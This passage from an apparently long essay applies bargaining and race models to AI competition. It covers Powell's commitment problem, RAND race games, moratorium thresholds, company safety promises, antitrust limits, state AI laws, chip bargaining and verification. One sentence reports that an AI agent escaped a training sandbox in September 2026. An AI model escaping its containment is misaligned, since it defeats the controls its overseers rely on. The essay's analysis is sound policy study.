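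m_A + m_B + (1 − d)g > d,

where g is the difference between A's chance of winning if A builds up its forces and attacks, and A's chance if B does so. Suppose such a build-up would raise either side's chance from 0.50 to 0.55. Then g is 0.10, and war becomes attractive once each side is spending more than 0.06 on deterrence.

War saves money only if winning ends the need for arms. If the winner still had to spend 0.05 a round against other enemies, war would be worth 0.375, and m would have to exceed 0.125 for a state to prefer war. The rivalry may also end without a war. With m at 0.15 and a discount factor of 0.95, a state that expects to arm forever values peace at 7.0 and war at 8.0. If there is a one-in-twenty chance each round that the rivalry will end and both sides can disarm, peace is worth about 8.5, so the state does better by waiting.

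These requirements suggest that rivals will often arm and only occasionally fight. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, likewise treats arming as a more usual result of anarchy than war. The losses from arming can still be large. If each state spends 0.08 on arms, they stay at peace but together lose 0.16 of the stake every round, four-fifths of what a war would destroy.

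### Eisenhower's letter to Dulles

President Eisenhower considered this problem in a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, which Powell quotes. To deter the Soviet Union, the United States would have to be ready at any moment to inflict more damage than the Soviets could inflict in return. Eisenhower thought this would work, but he feared that if the expense continued indefinitely, it would "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". In that case, he wrote, Americans might have to consider whether they owed it to future generations to start a war at the best moment they could choose.

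The letter is an imperfect example of Powell's mechanism because the Soviet nuclear force was still small and expanding, which also gave Eisenhower the ordinary preventive reason to act early. The United States paid for deterrence until the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, without attacking it or becoming a dictatorship, which suggests that Eisenhower overestimated how hard the burden would be to bear.

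Eisenhower would have preferred to reduce the burden on both sides. In his "Chance for Peace" speech in April 1953, he proposed an easing of tensions that could include and lead to arms cuts, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. But he considered total disarmament largely unrealistic. According to the Eisenhower Foundation's summary of his view, any meaningful agreement would need extremely strict international inspection, which he believed the Soviet Union would never accept. He also worried about the United States' position if all atomic weapons disappeared, since it was ahead in them.

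### Containment and the Iraq War

Eisenhower chose between paying for arms and fighting. Coe (2012) argues in *Economic Origins of War and Peace* that states in general treat the two as substitutes. A commitment problem explains why rivals do something wasteful, but not why they fight when they could arm, impose sanctions or support each other's enemies. Coe expects war only when it is the least wasteful of these options. Models that leave out the alternatives will therefore predict too many wars.

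Coe's main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States contained Iraq with economic sanctions, nearby forces, no-fly zones, weapons inspections and occasional strikes. Coe notes that even strong advocates of war believed these measures could hold back Iraq's weapons programs as long as the United States kept them up. But if the United States stopped, Iraq could rebuild the programs, and Iraq had no way to commit itself not to. The United States therefore had to maintain containment indefinitely or remove the Iraqi government, and Coe argues that it invaded when containment came to seem more expensive than war.

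Debs and Monteiro's account of the same war, by contrast, depends on the United States not knowing whether Iraq had a secret program. On Coe's account, the expense of containment could have led to war even if the United States had known. Its underestimate of the war's cost matters more than its uncertainty about the program. With an accurate forecast of that cost, the United States might have found containment cheaper and not gone to war, even without learning more about Iraq's weapons.

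Coe also concludes that stopping a war of this kind can leave both sides worse off. If each state spends 0.15 on arms, peace is worth 0.35 to each and war 0.40. Suppose outsiders threaten sanctions that would raise the share destroyed by war from 20 to 35 percent. War is then worth only 0.325 to each state, so they stay at peace, but each gets 0.35 instead of the 0.40 it expected from fighting. These values reflect only what the two governments care about. A government that gives little weight to its soldiers' lives, or to its enemy's civilians, may find a war worthwhile even if it is terrible for everyone else.

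### How much AI spending is arming?

Unlike a tank, a data center can serve customers, so a country may have reason to build one even if it has no enemies. AI spending therefore counts as arming only to the extent that it exceeds what the country would spend if its rival spent nothing, and measuring the cost of rivalry requires knowing that amount. If a country spends 100 on AI and would have spent 80 anyway, rivalry accounts for 20. If that 20 also brings in 5 from customers, the net cost is 15.

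Published investment figures don't separate spending driven by rivalry from spending that would happen anyway. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites a 2023 projection of $200 billion a year in private AI investment, which is probably much too low now. It also cites estimates that AI could be worth $17 trillion to $26 trillion a year to the world economy, which would give investors plenty of reason to spend even without a foreign rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the Chinese company Alibaba announced a superintelligence plan with more than $53 billion of investment. Critics of a ban on superintelligence cite the plan as evidence that China would keep going if the United States stopped, but Alibaba also sells computing to businesses and might spend much of this money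 anyway.

These sums are small compared with the spending that would cause a war through Powell's mechanism. In the example, a state holding 0.5 would fight only if m exceeded 0.1, a fifth of what it had. Alibaba's whole plan is roughly 0.3 percent of China's annual output. Even $2 trillion a year, ten times the 2023 projection, would be about 7 percent of American output, and only part of it would count as arming.

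An AI race may do more harm through skipped safety work than through the money spent on it. This harm doesn't appear in any budget, and a country that skips a year of testing may even seem to be saving money. Suppose racing adds one percentage point to the chance that both countries lose everything. On average, each then loses 1 percent of all it would ever have had, which is like spending 1 percent of its income on arms every year from now on.

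### When both countries would rather go slow

A model by Abraham and colleagues at RAND centers on this cost. Two countries have the same information, and each chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country gets a payoff of A, and the other gets a smaller payoff, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Both countries lose c if either accelerates.

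Going faster while the rival goes slow is therefore worth an extra (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, the gain from accelerating is 2.4 before subtracting the harm c. The table gives one country's expected payoff.

| Shared harm (c) | This country's pace | If its rival goes slow | If its rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slow | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| 1 | Accelerated | 7.4 | 5.0 |
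| 4 | Slow | 6.0 | −0.4 |
| 4 | Accelerated | 4.4 | 2.0 |

When the harm is 1, each country does better to accelerate whatever the other does. Both end up with 5, although each would have had 6 if both had gone slow. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it resembles the case of the two armies that could both be half the size. Each country has the same chance of being first as if both had gone slow, so both suffer the harm and gain nothing from it.

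When the harm is 4, a country that expects its rival to go slow has no reason to cheat, but it still does better to accelerate if it expects its rival to accelerate. It should go slow only if it thinks the chance that its rival will go slow is above 60 percent. That threshold is 2.4 divided by the harm, c, so it falls to 10 percent when the harm is 24.

It never falls to zero, because in this model the harm occurs whenever either country accelerates, even if the careful one wins, so a country can't prevent the harm by going slow once its rival is racing. Suppose instead that the harm occurs only if the country that accelerated wins. Going slow then helps even against a racing rival, because the careful country may win. With the same numbers, each country would go slow whatever the other did once c exceeded 12. A government's choice therefore depends as much on whether it thinks caution can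 help against a reckless rival as on how bad it thinks a disaster would be.

### Repeated choices and the approach of AGI

In a second version of the model, the countries choose in every round until AGI arrives, and each earns something from ordinary AI until then. They can now agree to go slow and threaten to accelerate permanently if either cheats.

This can make restraint stable even when the harm is only 1. Suppose each country earns 0.5 a round if both go slow and 0.3 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 0.6. The agreement holds as long as the chance that AGI arrives in any round is below about 45 percent. Above that, the countries expect too few further rounds for the threat to deter them from trying to get AGI first.

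Abraham and colleagues keep this chance the same in every round, but note that it may rise as knowledge accumulates. If so, an agreement that works while AGI is far away could fail as AGI gets close, much as in Tan's model. The agreement also depends on monitoring, because the threat works only if each country notices when the other accelerates.

Root, also writing for RAND, is less optimistic about repetition. In Root's basic model, the economies of the United States and China would grow fastest if the two cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Repeated play, the option of striking first, and "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI all make matters worse. The two results are compatible because repetition helps when the main effect of cheating is to end a profitable arrangement, but can hurt if an advantage gained in one round carries over into the next, as it does when power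 is shifting. Sabotage also wastes more than racing does, because a damaged data center serves no customers.

### When a moratorium is in a state's own interest

In Roussel and colleagues' model, one country can be ahead, and losing control of AI can be much worse than losing the race. Each country can race or pause. If a country races and wins, its system has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Pausing removes that risk from its own system but makes the country less likely to win. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is a loss of C for both countries.

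The formulas give two thresholds for C. Above the lower one, a country will pause if its rival pauses, and above the higher one, it will pause even if its rival races. The table applies the formulas to two equally capable countries.

| Situation | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses whatever its rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Loser gets nothing; capability largely decides the winner | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
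| Loser gets nothing; chance matters more | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| Loser gets 0.3; capability largely decides the winner | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

In the top row, both countries race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. Many people would put the ratio far higher than 1.6, since losing control could mean human extinction. Between 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, so the result depends on trust. Above 8.9, both countries pause without needing to trust each other.

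A clear lead can make a pause harder to sustain. Suppose the leading country would win 88 percent of the time if both paused. If only the other country races, its chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 percent. When the loser gets nothing and C is 2, the leader does better to pause even though its rival is racing, because it has little to gain from hurrying. The rival does better to race, because it has little to lose. It will join the pause only when C exceeds about 3.6. If the United States is well ahead of China, then, American willingness to pause is weak evidence of what China would do.

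The word "moratorium" is somewhat misleading, because in the equations one country still wins when both pause. Pausing therefore means developing superintelligence slowly and safely. A ban that kept both countries from building it would have different payoffs. For example, the leader would give up a victory it could otherwise expect to win safely.

The results also depend on the assumption that pausing removes all the danger. A government that thinks disaster is nearly as likely at a slower pace has little reason to slow down. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys of researchers about how likely bad outcomes from AI are, not on estimates of how much a race would add to the risk. If a careful project still had a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and racing gave the same speed advantage, the 1.6 in the top row would rise to about 6.

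Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking loss of control more seriously. They point to open letters from researchers, opinion polls, and the AI safety institutes that several governments have founded since 2023. This is better evidence of public concern than of how governments would trade safety against power, since a government can found a safety institute and still race. The American AI action plan of July 2025, which Abraham and colleagues cite, stresses national leadership.

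### A race dangerous enough to fight over

Together with Powell's mechanism, these models suggest a reason to attack even if neither side is becoming stronger. Suppose A and B each expect to keep half the stake, but their race has a chance r of destroying everything. The race is then worth 0.5(1 − r) to each. A war that ended the race would be worth 0.4 to each if the winner then developed AI safely. Both would prefer war once r exceeded 20 percent. At 15 percent they would still prefer to race, unless they considered the catastrophe worse than losing the stake.

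A war that destroyed more than half the stake would be worth less than 0.25 to each, so r would have to exceed 50 percent for war to be attractive. A raid could be attractive at a much lower r. If A could stop B's program at a loss of 0.05 a round and then develop its own system safely, A would gain from the raid once r exceeded 10 percent. Protecting data centers would make such a raid less likely, but both countries would still be in a race that might destroy them. An agreement to go slow would be worth nearly 0.5 to each if it removed most of the danger and inspection cost little.

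## Racing between companies that courts and governments can bind

If two states agreed to slow AI development, nobody could enforce the agreement. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all operate under American law, so a company that breaks a contract can lose in court, and one that attacks a rival's data center commits a crime. Companies can still race, but preventive attack is much less of a worry between them than between states.

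A court could deter two companies from racing by fining any company that speeds up. In the race model by Abraham and colleagues, with companies in place of the two countries and the shared harm set at 1, each company gains 1.4 by speeding up if its rival goes slow, and 2.4 if its rival speeds up too. If the fine were certain, a fine above 1.4 would make an agreement to go slow stable, and one above 2.4 would make each company go slow whatever it expected its rival to do. If inspectors caught only half the violators, the fines would have to be twice as large.

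A state can solve the commitment problem between racing companies if it has a rule, a way to detect violations and a penalty large enough to deter them. So far the companies have mostly made promises that no court would enforce.

### Promises a company makes alone

OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years. The clause was still in the charter in June 2026, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement from that April, omits it. Altman wrote instead that OpenAI expects periods of working with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside.

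The promise was weak even before that. OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and how close the rival is to AGI, and no other company has a contract that would let it sue. The clause demanded little of OpenAI while AGI seemed distant. It would demand the most when a rival was about to win, which is when OpenAI would most want to ignore it. In September 2026 David Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, remarked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race. OpenAI has kept competing. It could reasonably reply that commercial success doesn't prove that a company is close to AGI, but the clause leaves that judgment to OpenAI.

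Companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous, and some of these contain an escape clause. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2024. The wording of these clauses may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework, and put the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20 percent. A rival that skipped such monitoring could use that computing power for training.

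An escape clause can discourage cheating, because a company gains less from lowering its standards if it knows its rival will do the same. The threat to accelerate keeps racers restrained in a similar way in the repeated race model. But the company that invokes the clause also judges whether its rival has cheated, and if it judges wrongly, both may end up with weaker safeguards.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a broader conditional statement from Anthropic. The company expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A binding promise of this form would solve a Prisoner's Dilemma. But Anthropic is only predicting its own behavior, and several companies could all make the same prediction while each waited for the others.

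Companies sometimes accept a loss without an agreement. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox meant to isolate it. OpenAI says the pause hurt it competitively. But the pause lasted about eleven days, and OpenAI had its own reasons to fix the problem, so the episode is poor evidence that a company would hold back for a year while a rival overtook it.

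### The dispute over common limits

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies promise one another to keep to agreed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

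Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it a one-in-five chance has a perplexity of 5. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of this number, called loss.

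Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Companies measure loss after pretraining, when a model has only learned to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns to solve science problems and write code, and none of this affects the measured loss. If the companies agreed to stop at a perplexity of 5, one that reached the limit could move its computing power into reinforcement learning, and its models would keep improving while their perplexity stayed at 5. Kaplan expects a limit on loss to push companies to do this.

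Tracking more metrics could fix part of the problem. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. If the figures on computing power were detailed enough, they might reveal a move into reinforcement learning.

Even if Kaplan and Pachocki settled all of this, the companies would still have no binding agreement. A good measure would let each company see that a rival had cheated and speed up in response, as in the repeated race model. But the threat of speeding up weakens as AGI gets close, when the limits would matter most. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman left open who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

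In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes that every leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic has begun doing this voluntarily. The arrangement could let rivals verify each other's conduct without learning each other's secrets. For example, METR saw the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the October 2026 assessment to avoid helping other developers, so a rival that trusted METR could rely on its conclusions.

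Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that supervisors influence banks only because the government can impose serious penalties. The objection is right about enforcement. An evaluator without legal powers can report that a company has broken its word, which may embarrass the company or prompt its rivals to speed up, but the evaluator can't make the company stop.

### When the law forbids the promise

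The obvious remedy is a contract with penalties. American antitrust law may make such a contract illegal.

The Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn some kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. Felstead argues that a joint pause could fall into this group, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products. A safety motive would not necessarily make the pause legal. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the defense.

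Felstead compares several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities and others pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk because the companies have no agreement. Separate contracts with a common auditor are easier to defend than a formal agreement between the companies, which is the riskiest version, but one company's failure still restricts another's output. The commitments, inspections and penalties that would make a pause credible are also evidence that the companies agreed to restrict output.

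Two companies that sign a pause agreement may face antitrust lawsuits for triple damages, a risk that states do not run when they sign a treaty, even one that nobody will enforce. Courts also generally refuse to enforce contracts that break antitrust law, so neither company could count on making the other keep the agreement.

OpenAI's proposals differ in their wording. Altman and Brockman call for an agreement, while Kaplan describes Pachocki's version as one in which companies individually adopt common limits. Individual adoption is legally safer but easier to abandon. OpenAI's charter raises a similar difficulty. OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own, but the charter leaves the details to agreements with the project it would assist, which would probably be a competitor.

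There is good reason to keep antitrust rules, because the leading companies could use a joint pause to protect their position and charge more. Hanley and Rao (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Felstead also opposes a general exemption and suggests official guidance on safety agreements. A cleaner solution would be a statute requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds, because companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring.

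### What state laws make binding

Three states have passed laws on the largest AI developers. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and, for the Illinois audits, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
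| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

California's law makes some promises binding. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for each violation. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that wants to relax its safeguards because a rival has done so can therefore weaken its framework and comply with the weaker version. The Illinois audits should make violations harder to hide, but auditors can't hold a company to a promise it has lawfully withdrawn.

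None of these laws limits how capable a model may be or how fast a company may develop the next one. The fines would also be far too small to enforce such a limit. In the race example, a company goes slow against a racing rival only if the fine exceeds 30 percent of the difference in value between winning and losing. If winning were worth $100 billion more than losing, the fine would have to exceed $30 billion. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers.

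A government could instead take away the prize by barring any company that sped up from selling its system. In the example, that company would be left with the loser's payoff of 2. After the shared harm, it would get 1 by speeding up and at least 2.6 by going slow. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that Amodei wanted the government to have a similar power to block dangerous deployments, which went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Even then, a company could use an unreleased model to speed up its own research.

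In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and called for speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, along with audits and embedded evaluators. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that pacing will need both collective action by companies and government measures that change their incentives.

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary promises. Leaders of major AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight at the White House on September 29, 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* notes that the accord creates no binding rules, although Open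 Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

### Rivals beyond the reach of American courts

A federal limit on how fast companies develop AI could stop American companies from racing each other, but it would not bind Chinese ones. Amodei gives this as one reason for rejecting a complete pause, since he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

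However strict a domestic limit is, it can delay American progress by no more than the length of the American lead before China catches up. Suppose the lead is seven months, the average gap that Epoch AI found, and that both countries would otherwise advance at the same pace. If American companies stopped completely, China would catch up in seven months. If they worked at half speed, China would catch up in 14 months, and American progress would again be seven months behind where it would have been without the limit.

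Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. On these numbers, American law alone could not provide that much time without the United States losing its lead. It could provide more time if Chinese companies depend on copying American models, because they would then slow down too. Amodei also supports export controls, which could slow Chinese companies further, and trying to coordinate with China.

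A race between countries also gives the government a reason not to enforce its own rules. Altman and Brockman write that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. If China began to catch up, Congress might repeal the speed limit, and companies that expected a repeal would have reason to prepare for the race.

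## Bargaining over chips, compute and other sources of power

American law can slow American companies, but slowing China as well would take a deal. In the running example, B attacks because A's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.5 to 0.9 and B cannot rely on A to hold back afterwards. Under a deal, A could give up part of its new strength before gaining it, so that B need not rely on a promise about how A will behave once it is stronger.

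### Giving up strength in advance

Chadefaux argues that most models of war let states divide territory but overlook that they could also negotiate over armies and weapons. In his two-round model, which assumes complete information, each offer divides both the territory and the military resources that decide who would win in the next round. War never happens in this model, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been.

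In the running example, if war destroys a fifth of the stake and both states are very patient, B attacks only when A's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 0.25. If A scraps enough weapons to limit the rise to 0.25, it will later get 0.60 of the stake per round instead of 0.72, but that is still more than the 0.40 it would have got from war. B does as well as it would by fighting, and it doesn't have to trust A as long as A can't quickly rebuild.

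Chadefaux's main historical example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States was about to overtake Britain at sea, and Japan was building fast. The three countries, with France and Italy, agreed to limit their fleets in a deal that required destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept his navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's so as not to provoke an attack. Chadefaux suspects that states often hold back this way without negotiating. That is plausible but hard to test, since a state may also stay weak because it is poor or has other priorities.

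Chadefaux also shows that such bargains can fail when a resource can't be divided finely. A state with one nuclear weapon can't give up half of it, and keeping the weapon may alarm its rival while surrendering it leaves the state exposed. Bargains can also fail because a country that disarms to reassure one rival becomes weaker against others. In the example, A gains 0.20 a round by scrapping weapons and avoiding war, so it will refuse if it would lose more than that by being weaker in its dealings with other states.

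Domestic politics can also hinder arms control. A gunman attacked Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, in 1930 after he signed another naval agreement. A new leader may also abandon a predecessor's concessions. But according to New Books Network, Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that the uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by social unrest can make arms control possible.

The obstacle most relevant to AI is that a source of power may also be a source of wealth. China, for example, might refuse to slow its economic growth to reassure its neighbors. Chadefaux finds that war can then occur if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one, because the rising state won't give up much now to keep the peace later. He guesses that the most dangerous pair would be a rising democracy and a declining autocracy. That would describe an American lead over China,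 though he warns that nobody can directly observe how patient a government is.

### When one concession leads to another

Sometimes a declining state must concede something that makes its rival even stronger. The Golan Heights, a plateau between Israel and Syria, are an example. Whoever holds them has the high ground, so a state that gave them up to settle one dispute would be weaker in the next, and it might seem safer to fight than to make the first concession.

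Fearon showed in a 1996 paper, which Powell discusses, that gradual concessions need not end in war. Suppose A makes the demands, B can refuse only by fighting, and A's chance of winning always equals its share of the stake. They start with half each, war destroys a fifth of the stake, and the discount factor is 0.95. A can then safely demand about 0.6 percentage points more in the first round. B accepts because it keeps nearly 0.50 that round, while war would give it an expected 0.40 a round, and the difference makes up for being slightly weaker later. B's share shrinks by about 1.2 percent a round and halves in about 56 rounds, and B does no better overall than if it had fought at the start.

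This works only if a small concession has a small effect on power. Conceding a ridge or a mountain pass may change the odds all at once. Powell finds that such a jump brings war between very patient states at the same threshold as other shifts in power, which is d/(1 − d), or 0.25 when war destroys a fifth of the stake. The table assumes even odds before the concession.

| Jump in A's chance of winning | B gets per round by fighting now | B keeps after conceding if B makes the offers | B keeps after conceding if A makes the demands |
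|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

That threshold applies when the conceding state makes the offers. If A makes the demands instead, a much smaller jump can cause war, as with other shifts in power. In this case, a jump of any size can cause war.

States can try to reduce the jump in power that comes with gaining a territory by barring its military use. Israel and Syria had demilitarized zones along their border after the war of 1948, but these did not prevent the war of 1967, in which Israel captured the Golan Heights.

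### Chips, factories and model weights

Of the main sources of power in AI, chips are the easiest to trade in steps. The United States can sell China a few thousand, see what happens, and then sell more or stop. It can't take back the chips it has delivered, but each shipment adds only a little to China's strength. But if AI could take over AI research only in a country with a certain amount of computing power, the shipment that brought China to that amount would matter far more than the ones before it.

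Export controls can also cause a jump in the other direction. If the United States suddenly cut off sales and China expected this to leave it permanently behind, China would be in B's position. Vaynman and Volpe, in their chapter for Perry World House, doubt that the controls are so powerful, since Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have kept building competitive models despite them. If they are right, the controls are less dangerous than they look, but an offer to relax them is worth less to China.

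Chip fabrication plants in Taiwan are more like the Golan Heights, because taking the island would bring control of all of them at once. If the plants still worked, the gain could be large enough to fight over, but a war might well wreck them and leave nobody with their output. Although control of the plants is hard to divide, the United States and China could bargain over how much of the output each may buy. Building plants elsewhere would make control of the island matter less, but this takes years. Taiwan would also have its own view of any bargain over its main industry.

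Model weights are the numbers a company obtains by training an AI model. Anyone who copies them gains the whole model at once and can't be made to give it up. But a copy only brings the recipient level with the leader, without taking anything from the leader, and the recipient still needs chips to run it. Sharing weights could therefore reassure a rival that feared falling behind. A more gradual option is to sell access to the model over a network. The supplier can expand or cut off this access, but the buyer then has to rely on the supplier.

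*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a country gains little by racing to build AI if rivals can steal its model weights, but that securing the weights gives rivals more reason to attack. Tight security may also mean concentrating the project in a few places, which makes it easier to destroy.

### When knowing is enough

A limit on chips or training is of little use if the other side can secretly exceed it. Verification, which means checking whether a party is keeping an agreement, can expose cheating but doesn't stop or punish it. *The Manhattan Trap* distinguishes verification from a commitment device, which changes what a state would gain by cheating. Verification leaves the gains and losses the same and only gives each state more information about what the other is doing.

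Knowledge can be enough in a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. Suppose each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. These numbers come from the paper but are arranged here to fit its description of the game. A state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will, so even imperfect verification would be enough. If racing alone were worth 9, the state would need to be more than 50 percent sure. If racing alone were worth 12, the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma, where knowledge helps only if the game is repeated and each side can respond to cheating in time.

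*The Manhattan Trap* argues that superintelligence is a trust dilemma because racing could lead to war, loss of control, or the end of democracy in the winning country. But in one of its examples, a state races anyway. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If inspections convinced it that the chance of China building superintelligence was below 10 percent, it would stop, even without enforcement. This assumes that the United States wants only to survive. A government that also wanted to dominate its rivals might still build.

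### What inspectors learn

States seldom use verification to limit arms, which is odd if it can do this much. Military spending reached $2.7 trillion in 2016, according to Coe and Vaynman (2019) in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They think fear of secret cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a state can usually prove that it isn't arming by letting inspectors in. But the inspectors may also learn where its bases are weak or how to attack them, so an inspection that reveals enough to reassure one side may leave the other in danger.

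In their model, a deal must first give inspectors a good enough chance of catching a secret program. Suppose the discount factor is 0.95, and each attempt to cheat costs 0.2 and has a 10 percent chance of success. Success is worth 10 more to the cheater than the collapse of the deal. Inspectors must then catch at least 77 percent of attempts if complying is worth 1 more than collapse, but only 33 percent if it is worth 2 more. A more generous deal can therefore work with lighter inspections.

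The deal must also be safe for the state being inspected. In the running example, two equal states split the stake evenly, so each gets 0.50 from the deal and expects 0.40 from war. If inspections raise the inspecting state's chance of winning by 0.10, it expects 0.48 from war and keeps the deal. If they raise it by 0.15, it expects 0.52 and would rather attack. If only inspections that intrusive would catch enough cheating, no even-handed deal is possible.

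Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three rivalries that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it feared that the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The remaining doubts contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general limits without inspections. The limits on large warships succeeded because governments could check them through spying. The visibility of battleships may therefore explain the Washington treaty as much as the logic of Chadefaux's model does.

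### The dead zone

Much of AI, unlike warships, is not visible. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 military technologies to see which ones states can limit. They asked how easy it is to tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which affects how closely inspectors must look. They also asked how widely the economy and the armed forces use the technology, which affects how many unrelated secrets inspectors will see.

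| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognize** | Long-range missiles: few technical barriers to a deal | Warships and aircraft: deals can rely on spying or limited inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognize** | Nuclear technology: deals need intrusive inspections, but states can tolerate them | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: almost no deals |

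They call the bottom right cell the "dead zone" and place AI in it. An AI inspector might need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the system, whereas a nuclear inspector can visit a power plant without learning much about the rest of a country's forces.

*The Manhattan Trap* agrees about AI in general but makes an exception for superintelligence. A project to build superintelligence would need the largest data centers, which satellites can see, and no economy would yet depend on superintelligence. States could keep these sites separate from the computers that run military AI. But today's leading companies train their most advanced models to sell them, so the last step to superintelligence could look much like work on the next product. The paper concedes that its case would weaken if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power.

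In their Perry World House chapter, Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would keep military AI recognizable rather than limit AI itself. Members would give military systems digital watermarks, distinct hardware or isolated networks, and would share advanced military AI only with countries that adopted the same standards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group similarly sets conditions on access to nuclear technology.

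The proposal might make it easier to negotiate limits on drones or missiles later, but it does less to address a decisive shift in power. Vaynman and Volpe say the cartel would work only if the first state to reach AGI gained no massive advantage and any secret lead was short. Under those conditions, rivals have much less reason to fight over AI. China also couldn't learn how close a commercial laboratory in California was to superintelligence from a mark on every military drone.

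### Counting compute

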